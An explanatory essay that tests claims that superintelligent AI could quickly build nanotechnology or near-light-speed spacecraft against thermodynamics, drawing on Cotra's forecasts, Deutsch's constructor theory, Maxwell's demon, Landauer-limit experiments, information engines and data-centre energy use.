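# Can Enough Intelligence Turn Available Energy into Large Engineering Results, and at What Thermodynamic Cost?

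## What the claim says and the physics needed to test it

Every large engineering project uses energy, materials and time, and how much of each depends on what the builders know. A modern coal plant gets many times as much electricity from a tonne of coal as Thomas Edison's first station did in 1882, because engineers learned to make hotter boilers, better turbines and stronger steels. Some writers extend this pattern much further, claiming that an agent with enough intelligence and some energy could build almost anything the laws of physics allow, and could do it soon. The claim comes up most often in writing about superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at almost every mental task. A more general version, with no timeline, comes from the foundations of physics.

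### A forecast with a date

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation group METR, expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent technologies much faster than people could. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes her prediction that, a year or two into that process, the agents will likely develop "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" (machinery that builds things with molecular precision). That year or two begins roughly when AI takes over AI research. In March 2026, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra put the chance of that happening by the end of the year at about 10%, and thought it was much more likely over the following three to five years.

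In a post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures how fast the physical world would then change by how many years of progress in batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, at the human pace of the past two decades, would happen in each calendar year. On the fastest view she describes, AI improves its own software for some months and then needs only months, weeks or days to create what would have taken people centuries. On a slower view, the self-improvement loop is complete only once machines also run the factories and mines that supply AI, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect no such acceleration. Cotra does not adopt the fastest view in the post, though she told 80,000 Hours that there is a good chance of 10,000 years' worth of progress by 2050.

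Cotra's version of the claim accepts physical limits. In another Planned Obsolescence post, she imagines a self-sufficient AI population that could power, repair and copy itself with every human gone. It would have to fight decay constantly, find new sources of power and cope with heating from its own industry, and its growth would stop at hard physical limits. People disagree about how far off those limits are and how quickly anyone could reach them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median is fifty. He points to robots that need repair after days of use, and to the unwritten know-how of chip-factory workers, which he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to recover if those workers vanished.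 Cotra answers that AI could train on that know-how or work it out again by trial and error.

### Deutsch's argument

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch states the general version of the claim in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he writes that any transformation the laws of nature do not forbid is "achievable, given the right knowledge" (quoted in Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*). In Scientific American's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he adds that only the laws of physics put insurmountable obstacles in the way of creating knowledge.

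*Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2012) gives the reasoning in full. It proposes rebuilding physics around the question of which transformations can be caused and which cannot, and it starts from three definitions. A *task* is a list of allowed inputs, each with its allowed outputs. In steelmaking, for example, the inputs are ore and fuel, and the outputs are steel and waste. A *constructor* is anything that can cause such a change and keep its ability to do so again, such as a catalyst, a factory or a living cell. A task is *possible* if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a constructor could perform it or on how well the constructor could retain its ability to do so again.

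He then argues by elimination. He supposes that nobody ever performs some possible task beyond a certain accuracy. This could be an accident of history, with no obstacle involved. If there is an obstacle, it could be a local shortage of knowledge or wealth, which doesn't make the task impossible. The only other kind of obstacle is one that would remain whatever anyone learned. But a true statement that no knowledge could ever overcome it would express a law of nature. The task would then have been impossible from the start, which contradicts the assumption that it is possible. So a possible task has no permanent obstacle.

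The logic holds, but it depends mostly on the definitions. Deutsch's "laws of nature" include regularities that emerge only at large scales, so any permanent barrier counts as a law. Fallible Pieces grants that the principle can look circular, since anyone who has the method for a job can do the job, and replies that the point is the absence of any further barriers. That reply is fair, but it gives a builder very little guidance. Deutsch counts a shortage of wealth as a removable obstacle, so a civilisation with a millionth of the energy it needs for a project has, in his terms, only a parochial problem.

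In Deutsch's account, energy use matters only if the task sets a limit on it. His example is the task of turning a mass *m* of hydrogen into at least a mass *M* of gold, using energy of at most *E*. Relativity makes this impossible when *E* is less than (*M* − *m*)*c*², and Deutsch presumes that no machine could come close to that minimum. Without the limit, a process that used an enormous amount of fuel to make the gold would perform the task just as well as an efficient one. Performing a task also excludes building the constructor and gathering its parts. Deutsch calls the version that includes those preliminaries "pharaonic", after the biblical slaves who had to find their own materials for bricks. In most real projects, someone has to pay for the preliminaries too.

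A task does not specify how long a constructor would take to perform it, as *Constructor theory of time* (2025) acknowledges. A possible task may also never be performed. *Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics* (2016) explains that perhaps nobody will build the constructor and give it the right inputs. Deutsch makes one bolder conjecture, that once there are universal constructors, machines that people can program to perform any possible task, wealth will consist almost entirely of knowledge. This conjecture is much closer to Cotra's forecast, and it needs evidence that the elimination argument cannot supply.

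### What "reliably" means

Constructor theory helps more with dependability. *Constructor Theory of Probability* (2015) points out that two dice sometimes show a seven, but that this does not mean anyone can roll a seven on demand within the rules of the game. In a similar example from Deutsch, random molecular motion assembles car parts into cars, but at an extremely low rate, and the parts rust much faster. A machine that works only until its battery dies is not dependable either, unless the task's inputs include a charged battery.

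*Reliably* means to any required accuracy short of perfection, by something that remains able to do the task again. *Counterfactuals in Macroscopic Quantum Physics* (2025) defines a task as possible if engineers could in principle build a series of ever better machines that approach perfect, repeatable performance as closely as they like. Real machines never reach that ideal because heat jostles their parts and wear accumulates, so Deutsch describes them with a looser task that tolerates stated amounts of error and wasted energy. For a working engineer, these tolerances become an error rate and a service life.

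Much of Lee's scepticism concerns these quantities. He recalls that ten years ago, the self-driving car company Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and observers tried to predict when it would reach 99.99%, which proved very hard. Even after an existence proof, building a dependable machine can take much more work, and constructor theory gives no estimate of how much.

### The missing estimate

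The Epoch AI essay divides forecasts like Cotra's into two claims. The first is that automated research will quickly make AI much better than human experts, which the essay calls quite plausible. The second is that enough of these AIs will build science-fiction technology within a couple of years. Whether they could depends on how hard the particular technology is to build, and according to the essay, almost nobody is working that out. Economic forecasts do not answer the question, since a hundredfold rise in world output would not show whether anyone could build nanotechnology.

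As a remedy, it proposes extending exploratory engineering, which means working out from known physics what a technology that can't yet be built could do and would need. An analyst picks one technology, defines it concretely, and fixes some assumptions about the AI: how many copies run, how fast they think, and what machinery they control. The analyst then estimates the time or resources those AIs would need. Damon Binder's study of a solar industry run by robots was the only public example the authors could name.

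Exploratory engineering has had successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for the motion of rockets and calculated that liquid fuels could reach the speeds needed for space travel, while gunpowder could not. A rocket first reached space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke described worldwide communication through three satellites about 19 years before it was put into practice. Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked these cases because they worked, and that a full list including failures might look much less favorable. The two calculations also showed only that these goals were achievable, not how many engines would fail during development.

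One objection is that nobody can model a mind much smarter than their own. The essay's answer is to set a lower bound. If a billion AIs, each equal to a top human expert, could build molecular nanotechnology in a few years, then a billion smarter ones surely could too. Showing that expert-level AIs would fail, however, would not show that smarter ones would too. A thermodynamic limit applies equally to every builder, so an analyst can calculate it without modeling the AI.

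### Three readings of the claim

"Intelligence can turn energy into results" could mean that intelligence is a kind of energy source, so that a clever enough agent could use less energy than the physical minimum. Hardly anyone defends this openly, but loose talk about unlimited intelligence can imply it, and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence has compared some such talk with perpetual motion. Information about a system can be used to extract a little work from it. But erasing the record of one bit, the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question, releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature (the Landauer limit), which offsets the work gained.

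A more modest reading of the claim is that intelligence reduces waste. Nearly every real process uses more energy than the minimum it requires, and better design can save some of that excess but no more than all of it. If a factory uses twice the minimum, perfect knowledge can at most halve its energy use, unless the task changes.

Intelligence might also find a workable path sooner, with fewer failed attempts, or find an easier task that serves the same purpose. No thermodynamic formula limits that saving, and the forecasts of rapid progress rely mostly on it. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an article on the website accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that machines could think 10,000 times faster than people. Transistors switch billions of times a second and neurons fire at most about a hundred times, so machines would still be that much faster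 even if each neural spike took a thousand transistor steps in a row to match. At that speed, a year of human thinking would take about 53 minutes. But concrete would still need days to harden, and a month-long experiment would still take a month unless somebody thought of a quicker one.

### Work, heat and a cubic metre of water

*Work* is energy in a form, such as electricity, that a builder can use entirely to move, lift or make things. *Heat* is energy in the disordered motion of molecules, and only part of it can become work.

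Lifting one cubic metre of water (1,000 kilograms) by 100 metres takes 981,000 joules, or about 0.27 kilowatt-hours. This is the mass times the strength of gravity times the height (1,000 × 9.81 × 100). It is the job's *thermodynamic minimum*, the least work any method requires. A pump and motor that together turn 70% of their electricity into lift would use about 1.4 million joules, of which about 420,000 would become *waste heat*. If all of that heat went into the water, the water would warm by about a tenth of a degree.

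Most of those 420,000 joules are now useless, although no energy has disappeared. The reason is *entropy*, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit what is known about a system. If there are *W* equally likely arrangements, the entropy is *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Warm water can share its energy among its molecules in more ways than cool water, so warming it raises its entropy. The *second law of thermodynamics* states that the total entropy of an isolated system never falls. Work can therefore turn entirely into heat, but no repeatable process can turn heat entirely back into work without changing something else. Deutsch uses this as his example of a possible task whose reverse is impossible.

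The law also limits how much work heat can yield. Heat *Q* leaving a hot body at temperature *T*ₕ (in kelvin, counted from absolute zero) lowers that body's entropy by *Q*/*T*ₕ. To make up for this, an engine must deliver some heat to colder surroundings at temperature *T*꜀, raising their entropy by at least as much. The heat it gives up is therefore at least *Q* × *T*꜀/*T*ₕ, which leaves at most *Q* × (1 − *T*꜀/*T*ₕ) for work. With steam at 800 kelvin and a river at 290, at most 64% of the heat can become work. From the slightly warmed water, an ideal engine could recover only about 70 of the 420,000 joules.

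Warming the water added those 70 joules to its *free energy*, the part of a system's energy that can become work in given surroundings. For a system that starts and ends at the temperature of its surroundings, free energy equals energy minus temperature times entropy. The thermodynamic minimum for such a change is the resulting rise in free energy. If free energy falls, the change can run without outside work and might even supply some.

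Knowledge can help the person with the pump in two ways. A better machine might reduce the energy used from 1.4 million joules towards the minimum of 981,000. Somebody might also notice a spring 60 metres up the hill, which leaves only 40 metres to lift and a minimum of 392,000 joules. Using the spring replaces the task with an easier one, and the minimum for the original task stays the same. The same distinction applies to Cotra's spacecraft. A one-tonne craft moving at 90% of the speed of light carries about 1.2 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, roughly the electricity that the whole world generates in a year, before any losses in the launcher. Knowledge can't reduce that figure for a craft of that mass and speed, but a designer who can use a one-gram probe instead needs only a millionth of the energy.

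### Doing it faster, and getting rid of the heat

*Power* is energy per unit of time, and one watt is one joule per second. The lift needs at least 272 watts if it takes an hour, or about 16,000 watts if it takes a minute. The minimum energy is the same in both cases, but in practice the faster lift usually uses more. Friction in a pipe grows roughly with the square of the flow speed, so pushing the water through in half the time about quadruples the energy lost to friction. A wider pipe would reduce the loss but require more steel, which takes energy to make.

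Fast work also produces heat fast, and the heat has to go somewhere or the machine gets hotter. On the ground, air and water can carry it off. In empty space a machine can only radiate it, or throw hot material overboard. The *Stefan-Boltzmann law* gives the rate at which a hot surface radiates:

*P* = *εσAT*⁴

Here *A* is the area, *T* the temperature in kelvin and *σ* a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The factor *ε* runs from 0 to 1 and describes how good a radiator the surface is. A perfect radiator at 300 kelvin, near room temperature, sheds about 460 watts per square metre. At 600 kelvin it sheds sixteen times as much. (Any sunlight or other radiation that the surface absorbs counts against this.)

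So a plant in space that must lose a billion watts of heat needs about 2.2 square kilometres of radiating surface at 300 kelvin, but only 0.14 at 600. However, an engine that rejects its waste heat at a higher temperature can do less work. If it is fed with heat at 1,200 kelvin, it can turn at most 75% of that heat into work when it rejects the rest at 300 kelvin, and at most 50% at 600. This trade-off between radiator area and work becomes severe for the largest proposals, such as taking a planet apart to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun.

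### Five questions for any feat of engineering

The same questions apply to an engine one molecule in size and to the dismantling of a planet:

1. What is the least energy that physics permits for the job?
2. How much energy do the builders spend in practice, or how much does the proposal assume, and does that figure include making the machines?
3. What did knowledge save, and did it save energy, time or failed attempts?
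4. How long does the work take?
5. How dependably does it succeed, and can the same equipment do it again?

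## A one-molecule engine: how much work information can buy

In a letter of December 1867, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being quick and small enough to follow single molecules. It guards a tiny door between two chambers of gas at the same temperature, letting fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other. One chamber warms while the other cools, and an engine could then run on the temperature difference. Since the door can be arbitrarily light and frictionless, the being seems to get work out of gas at a single temperature just by watching the molecules, which the second law forbids. Lord Kelvin later called the being a demon, and it is now known as *Maxwell's demon*.

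Here intelligence really does look like an energy source, and a simplified version of the case is easy to calculate exactly.

### Szilard's box

In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the demon's job to one molecule and one yes-or-no question. His engine is a box with a single molecule in it, in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature *T* (physicists call such surroundings a *heat bath*). Each cycle has four steps:

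1. **Partition.** The demon slides a thin wall into the middle of the box. The molecule is now in the left half or the right half, with equal probability.
2. **Measurement.** The demon looks to see which half holds the molecule and records the answer, which is one bit.
3. **Expansion.** The demon ties a weight to the wall so that the weight rises as the wall moves towards the empty half. The molecule keeps hitting the wall and pushes it along. It loses a little energy with each push and gets it back from the warm box.
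4. **Reset.** When the molecule has the whole box again, the demon removes the wall and clears its record for the next round.

A gas of one molecule in a volume *V* exerts an average pressure of *kT*/*V*. Adding up pressure times change in volume, from half the box to the whole box, gives the work:

*W* = ∫ (*kT*/*V*) d*V* = *kT* ln 2

The natural unit of energy at this scale is *kT*, about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. The engine therefore yields at most 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per cycle, and it reaches that maximum only if the wall moves slowly enough for the molecule to stay at the temperature of the bath. Without the measurement, the demon wouldn't know which way to hang the weight and would gain nothing on average.

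After the expansion, the box is back in its original state, the weight is higher, and the bath has lost *kT* ln 2 of heat. The only other change is in the demon's record.

### What it costs to clear the record

Szilard thought that the demon's measurement produced the entropy that offset the work it extracted. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, realised that some measurements need not increase entropy. Looking at the molecule amounts to copying its position into a blank memory, which a machine can in principle do reversibly. In 1982 Charles Bennett pointed out that the demon, whose memory is finite, must eventually erase old records to make room, and that this erasure produces the offsetting entropy.

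The memory can be modeled as a ball in one of two valleys, the left meaning 0 and the right meaning 1. After a measurement, each is equally likely, so the memory has an entropy of *k* ln 2. Resetting it means bringing the ball to the left valley wherever it started, which leaves only one possible state and an entropy of zero. Total entropy can't fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least *k* ln 2. They must therefore absorb at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. The reset takes at least that much work, and this minimum is exactly the amount of work the engine produced.

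Reading the memory first doesn't help. If the demon reads a 1 and moves the ball across, it still has to remember that it did so, which creates a new record to erase.

The demon could gain net work in two ways, neither of which breaks the second law. It could leave its records unerased and keep using fresh memory, in which case the blank memory is the fuel and supplies *kT* ln 2 of work per bit. Or it could run the engine in a hot bath at *T*ₕ and erase its memory in a cold one at *T*꜀, for a net gain of *k*(*T*ₕ − *T*꜀) ln 2 per bit. This gain is a fraction 1 − *T*꜀/*T*ₕ of the heat drawn from the hot bath, the same limit as for a steam engine working between those temperatures.

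### Is the argument circular?

In 1998 the philosophers of science John Earman and John Norton objected that this explanation begs the question. It assumes that total entropy can't fall in order to derive the minimum heat released by erasure, then uses that minimum to show that the demon can't make total entropy fall. Anyone who doubts the second law therefore has no reason to accept the minimum. Bennett later accepted the point but maintained that Landauer's principle still explains how real systems obey the second law.

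*Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) offers a stronger reply, that the principle follows rigorously from statistical physics. The argument can start from the microscopic laws of motion, which never merge two different states of an isolated system into one. If the memory ends up the same whether it held a 0 or a 1, the difference must survive in the untracked motions of surrounding molecules. The surroundings then have twice as many possible arrangements, which raises their entropy by *k* ln 2. This argument doesn't assume the second law outright, but it does assume that the surroundings start in thermal equilibrium, which a determined sceptic could question. Ruth Kastner, another philosopher of physics, argues that quantum uncertainty raises the entropy earlier, as soon as anything confines the molecule to one side.

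This dispute matters little to an engineer, because all these writers agree that nobody has a working demon. They disagree about which step of the cycle rules it out.

### Erasing one bit in the laboratory

Landauer's limit went untested for about fifty years because no thermometer could detect 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Experimenters eventually tested it by tracking a single particle's path and calculating the heat from the forces on it, a method that *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) credits to the physicist Ken Sekimoto.

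A team in Lyon published the first test in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in full. The memory was a glass bead two micrometres across, floating in water. A laser beam switched between two spots about a micrometre apart 10,000 times a second, creating two energy valleys that could each hold the bead. At high laser power, the barrier between the valleys was more than 8 *kT*, and the bead would have crossed it only about once every 3,000 seconds.

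To erase the bit, the team lowered the barrier to about 2.2 *kT* over one second. They then moved the water cell sideways at increasing speed, so that the drag pushed the bead towards the valley that stood for 0. Then they stopped the cell and raised the barrier again. The bead started in each valley equally often, and the procedure was the same either way. They tried pushes lasting 5 to 40 seconds and repeated the procedure a few hundred times for each setting.

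The average heat fell as the push got longer. The results fitted

*Q* = *kT* ln 2 + *B*/*τ*

where *τ* is the duration of the push and *B* is 8.15 *kT* seconds. When the team let the fit choose the limiting value for itself, it came out at 0.72 *kT*, against a theoretical 0.693. Single runs sometimes released less heat than the limit, and some even absorbed heat, because random kicks from the water happened to push the bead the right way. The limit applies only to the average.

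The agreement is good, but individual points carried an uncertainty of 0.15 *kT*, and the averages included only runs in which the bead ended up in the correct valley. At best, about 95% of runs did, because the bead could slip back while the barrier rose. Incomplete erasure has a smaller theoretical minimum, and the measurements stayed above that too. In one set of slow runs with 80% success, the minimum was 0.19 *kT* and the team measured 0.26 *kT*. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, attributes incomplete erasure in this type of experiment to incomplete control over the shape of the valleys. The feedback trap of 2014 dealt with this by calculating the desired force on the bead from moment to moment and applying it electrically.

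A test like this can show that a well-made eraser approaches the limit from above, but it can't rule out an eraser that goes below it. In another experiment in the 2019 review, researchers moved electric charge through a resistor. When the transfer erased no known information, the energy loss could be much less than *kT* ln 2, so the minimum loss seems to apply only to erasing a bit, not to handling it in other ways.

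### Why finishing faster costs more

The extra term *B*/*τ* comes from friction. Suppose a bead with drag coefficient *γ* has to travel a distance *L* in a time *τ*. Its speed is *L*/*τ*, the drag force is *γL*/*τ*, and the energy lost is force times distance:

*Q*(friction) = *γL*²/*τ*

Halving the time doubles the loss, whereas it quadrupled the loss in the earlier water pipe example, where the flow is turbulent. For the Lyon bead in water, *γL*² is about 4.6 *kT* seconds, the same order of magnitude as the 8.15 *kT* seconds that the team measured with a hand-tuned procedure.

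The same pattern appears in many slowly driven processes. A system needs time to adjust to each small change, and if the operator moves on too soon, the system lags behind and the operator has to do extra work. The lag is proportional to the speed, so the loss per second grows with the square of the speed. Since a faster job also takes less time, the total loss grows in proportion to the speed. In 2020 Karel Proesmans, Jannik Ehrich and John Bechhoefer showed that the extra work of erasing a bit likewise falls as 1/*τ*, so only an infinitely slow eraser would reach Landauer's limit.

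The rule fails when the system is driven too fast to stay close to equilibrium. In a memory with very little friction, a fast enough operation ends before the memory can exchange much heat with its surroundings. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) studies the transition to this fast regime.

According to the Lyon formula, erasing a bit in ten seconds takes about 1.5 *kT* of work, and getting within 1% of the limit would take about 20 minutes. These times are for a large bead in water. Better hardware, such as a smaller memory or one with less drag, reduces *B*, and so does a better-planned push, but neither can reduce the *kT* ln 2.

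A designer can also allow more time for each erasure by using more beads, though someone has to make them. A million beads working in parallel could erase a million bits in ten seconds, using 1.5 *kT* per bit. A single bead doing the same work in ten seconds would have ten microseconds per bit. If the formula still held at that speed, which it almost certainly wouldn't, each bit would take about 800,000 *kT*.

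### The general bound

Szilard's demon learns exactly one bit and makes no mistakes. Real controllers have faulty sensors and work on more complicated systems. Sagawa and Ueda (2007), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, worked out the most that such a controller could gain at a single temperature:

*W* ≤ −Δ*F* + *kTI*

Here −Δ*F* is the fall in the system's free energy, which is the most work anyone could extract without measuring the system. *I* is the *mutual information*, the amount by which the measurement reduces uncertainty about the system, in units where one bit equals ln 2. *Feedback control*, which means choosing each action based on measurements, can therefore add at most *kT* ln 2 of work for each bit of information gained about the system. If the measurements provide no information, the bound reduces to the ordinary second law.

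Errors reduce *I* quickly. If the demon misjudges the molecule's side one time in ten, *I* drops to 0.53 bits, and the most work the demon can extract falls by almost half.

For an engine running between a hot bath and a cold one, Sagawa and Ueda's limit on work is the usual share of the heat plus *kT*꜀*I*. With feedback, such an engine can exceed the efficiency limit of a steam engine if we don't count the energy that the controller uses to process its information. Sagawa and Ueda say explicitly that including this energy preserves the second law. Their proof assumes, among other idealisations, that the feedback step is perfectly reversible. *Universal validity of the second law of information thermodynamics* (2023) derives work limits for general measurement and feedback processes without requiring these assumptions.

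Even a demon that learns from experience faces a limit set by its environment. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (Fiderer, Barth and colleagues, 2025) defines this limit, the environment's *work capacity*, as the highest average rate at which any agent can expect to draw work from it. A well-designed agent can approach the limit but can't raise it. Earlier research had shown that the most efficient agent for reading a prewritten tape must predict what comes next. Fiderer and colleagues find that when an agent's actions affect what it will observe, agents that predict as well as possible are generally inefficient, and the best ones have to balance predicting against forgetting.

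### Engines that run on information

In *Information heat engine* (2010), a Japanese team, Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues, reported the first working engine of Szilard's type. They pinned a pair of plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across, to a glass surface so that the pair could only rotate. Electric fields created an energy landscape like a spiral staircase, with the height of each step comparable to the thermal energy. Left alone, the pair jumped at random and tended to drift down the staircase. A camera measured its angle every 44 milliseconds. If a random kick had carried the pair far enough up, a computer switched the field to put a barrier behind it.

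The pair of beads climbed when the field was switched 1.1 milliseconds after the measurement, the shortest delay tested. With a long delay it descended, because the information was out of date by the time the field switched. At the shortest delay, the pair gained on average 0.062 *kT* per cycle beyond the work that the field did on it. The measurement yielded 0.22 nats of information, so the engine achieved 28% of the theoretical maximum. Erasing the record of one cycle would take at least 0.22 *kT*, about three and a half times the gain. The demon was a camera and a computer. If they drew 100 watts together, they used about 10²² times as much power as the beads gained.

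Koski, Maisi and colleagues (2014) got much closer to the limit in *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron*. Their box consisted of two tiny metal islands at about 0.1 kelvin, with one extra electron that could tunnel between them. A detector found which island held the electron, and a quick change of voltage trapped it there. As the voltage slowly returned to its starting value, the electron began to hop again and absorbed heat from the metal. Over 2,944 cycles, the engine produced an average of 0.75 *kT* ln 2 of work per cycle. The average was 0.9 *kT* ln 2 when the feedback was correct, but wrong feedback pushed the electron into a high-energy state and lost far more than a correct cycle gained. Trapping the electron without knowing its location would have consumed about 1.55 *kT* ln 2 of work per cycle. Slower voltage changes brought the heat closer to the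 limit, as slower pushes had in Lyon.

At 0.1 kelvin, 0.75 *kT* ln 2 is less than 10⁻²⁴ joules, and running the refrigerator is extra.

Later teams aimed for power instead of efficiency. Saha, Lucero and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing power and velocity of an information engine*, held a heavy bead in water with a laser trap and measured its height every 20 microseconds. Whenever the bead jiggled upwards, they raised the trap to keep the gain in height, adjusting each move so that the trap did no net work on the bead. The best setting stored 1,066 *kT* per second, about ten thousand times the power of an earlier engine that also stored its output. The fastest bead travelled at 190 micrometres per second, comparable to the speed of fast-swimming marine bacteria.

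Their most useful result for a builder is that measuring more often raised the power at first and then stopped helping, because the bead can move only a limited distance between measurements. Beyond that point, the size of the bead, the stiffness of the trap, the friction of the water and the temperature limit the power.

Goerlich, Pollack and colleagues (2025), in *Piston-Like Information Engine I*, used eight particles instead of one, in a square box with walls of laser light. One wall moves inwards only when the strip next to it is empty, so it pushes against nothing. Squeezing the box to half its area this way stores 7.26 *kT* as pressure. When the team removed the wall, the escaping particles pushed a larger bead and did 3.16 *kT* of mechanical work on it, a little under half of what was available.

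They also calculated the step size that stores the most work per look on average. If the strip is empty with probability *p*, a successful step stores about *kT* ln(1/*p*), so wider strips store more work but are less often empty. The average gain per look is *p* times that amount, which reaches its maximum of *kT*/*e*, or 0.37 *kT*, when *p* is 1/*e*, or about 37%. Szilard's demon gets 0.69 *kT* from each look because it can use either answer, while this piston gains nothing when the strip is occupied.

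### Lifting one kilogram

All these engines obey the bound, and some come close to it, but their output is minute. Raising one kilogram by one metre takes 9.81 joules. At 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, a perfect Szilard engine at room temperature would need about 3.4 × 10²¹ bits to do it, and the demon would have to measure each one without error. The records would fill about 430 million one-terabyte drives. Erasing them would take at least 9.81 joules, so there would be no net gain in work.

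Saha and colleagues' bead engine, running at its highest power, would need about 70 billion years to do the lift, which is five times the age of the universe. Burning 0.6 milligrams of sugar releases as much energy as the lift requires.

So information is useless as a fuel for anything people can see. Even perfect measurements that took no energy to make wouldn't change this much, since 430 exabytes of data about molecules can yield at most 10 joules of work. Better engineering can't make information a practical fuel either, because the electron engine already reached three-quarters of the limit.

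### Steering is different

Extracting work directly from information is only part of what a controller does. A thermostat saves far more energy than could ever be extracted from its data, because it controls when the furnace runs. To judge how large this effect can be, it helps to know how much disorder a controller can remove for each bit it observes.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, answer this with another inequality:

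Δ*H*(with feedback) ≤ Δ*H*(without feedback) + *I*

Δ*H* is the reduction in the system's entropy, this time in bits, and the term without feedback is the largest reduction a controller can achieve without observing the system. Each bit of information the controller gains by observing can increase that reduction by at most one bit. The proof combines the system, the controller and the environment into one closed system whose total entropy stays constant. Any reduction in the system's entropy must then come from moving entropy elsewhere, which a controller can also do without observing, or from information the controller had about the system at the start.

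Their example is a switch that is on or off with equal probability, and a controller that can either leave it alone or flip it. Without observing the switch, the controller can't reduce the uncertainty, because the switch is still equally likely to be on or off after a flip. If the controller observes the switch first, it can flip it only when it is on, so that it always ends up off. One bit of observation therefore removes one bit of uncertainty.

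The blind term, however, can be enormous. Compressing a mole of gas (6 × 10²³ molecules) to half its volume at room temperature makes each molecule's position more certain by one bit. A demon with a trapdoor would have to watch the molecules to do this, but a piston does it without observing any of them, using about 1,700 joules of work, which leave as heat. Ordinary industry also imposes order by force and gives off waste heat, which is why a factory needs so little information about individual molecules.

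In 2023 the researcher John Wentworth made a closely related conjecture, that observing one extra bit could add at most one bit of "optimization." He measured optimization by how much someone who sees only the outcome can learn about a goal the agent chose freely. With help from commenters, he found that the conjecture was false. His counterexample is a channel that can carry a million bits but only passes them on if the sender supplies the right 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password gets about a billionth of a bit through on average, and seeing those 50 bits raises that to about a million.

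This does not contradict Touchette and Lloyd's bound. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* explains that their blind term is the best possible result over every starting situation, including one in which the password is already known. In that case a blind controller would remove a million bits of disorder, so the bound is at least a million bits. The result is also consistent with thermodynamics. Writing a million chosen bits over random ones releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules of heat, while knowing 50 bits can supply at most 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so most of the energy has to come from somewhere other than the password.

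*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, a reply to Wentworth by the LessWrong user dr_s, looks at what else the sender needs. It models a whole world as a string of bits that evolves by reversible rules, so no bit can be erased. A lock can still exist in this world, and one key can control any number of bits, but the user must know the rules that make it a lock. In the simplest version, each use also scrambles two "fuel" bits prepared beforehand, though other basic rules remove that need. Any unknown rules keep disturbing bits that the user was relying on, so useful knowledge decays exponentially.

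One commenter objected that the leverage is an illusion, because all the background knowledge should also count as observation. dr_s partly agrees. Written out in full, the rules always take up more bits than the result. But laws of nature are regular, and a short description can cover an enormous number of cases. Engineers routinely rely on this. For example, it takes only a few words to name the catalyst that makes ammonia, and every ammonia plant in the world can use that information.

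## AI computing: the energy cost of thinking

A machine uses electricity when it searches for a new catalyst. Some sceptics argue that thinking takes so much electricity that it limits how intelligent a machine can become. If they are wrong, and thinking uses little energy compared with smelting, hauling and launching, then an agent can save energy overall by doing a lot of computation to reduce the metal it needs, even slightly.

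### What one operation takes

AI engineers measure computing in *floating-point operations*, or FLOP. Carlsmith's 2020 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, defines one as an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers held in something like scientific notation. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second, and a petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Longer numbers need much more circuitry, and multiplying two 16-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes about sixteen times as much as multiplying two 4-bit numbers.

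NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt data centre full of its current Rubin chips at 7 × 10²⁰ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. If every chip runs at full capacity, that is 7 × 10¹² operations per joule, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. The same data centre performs less than a quarter as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

At the Landauer limit, the 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules the data centre uses per operation would erase about 50 million bits. An operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it erases eight bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. On that count, the data centre uses about five million times the minimum energy.

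The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but it doesn't perform FLOP, so Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a brain can do. His main method counts the signals crossing synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thinks each neuron fires once every one to ten seconds, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to model each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He compares the method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to build one but not the minimum needed.

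If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it gets 5 × 10¹³ operations from each joule, about seven times as many as the Rubin data centre. Across Carlsmith's main range of estimates for the brain, the data centre goes from 14 times more efficient than the brain at the low end to 700 times less efficient at the high end.

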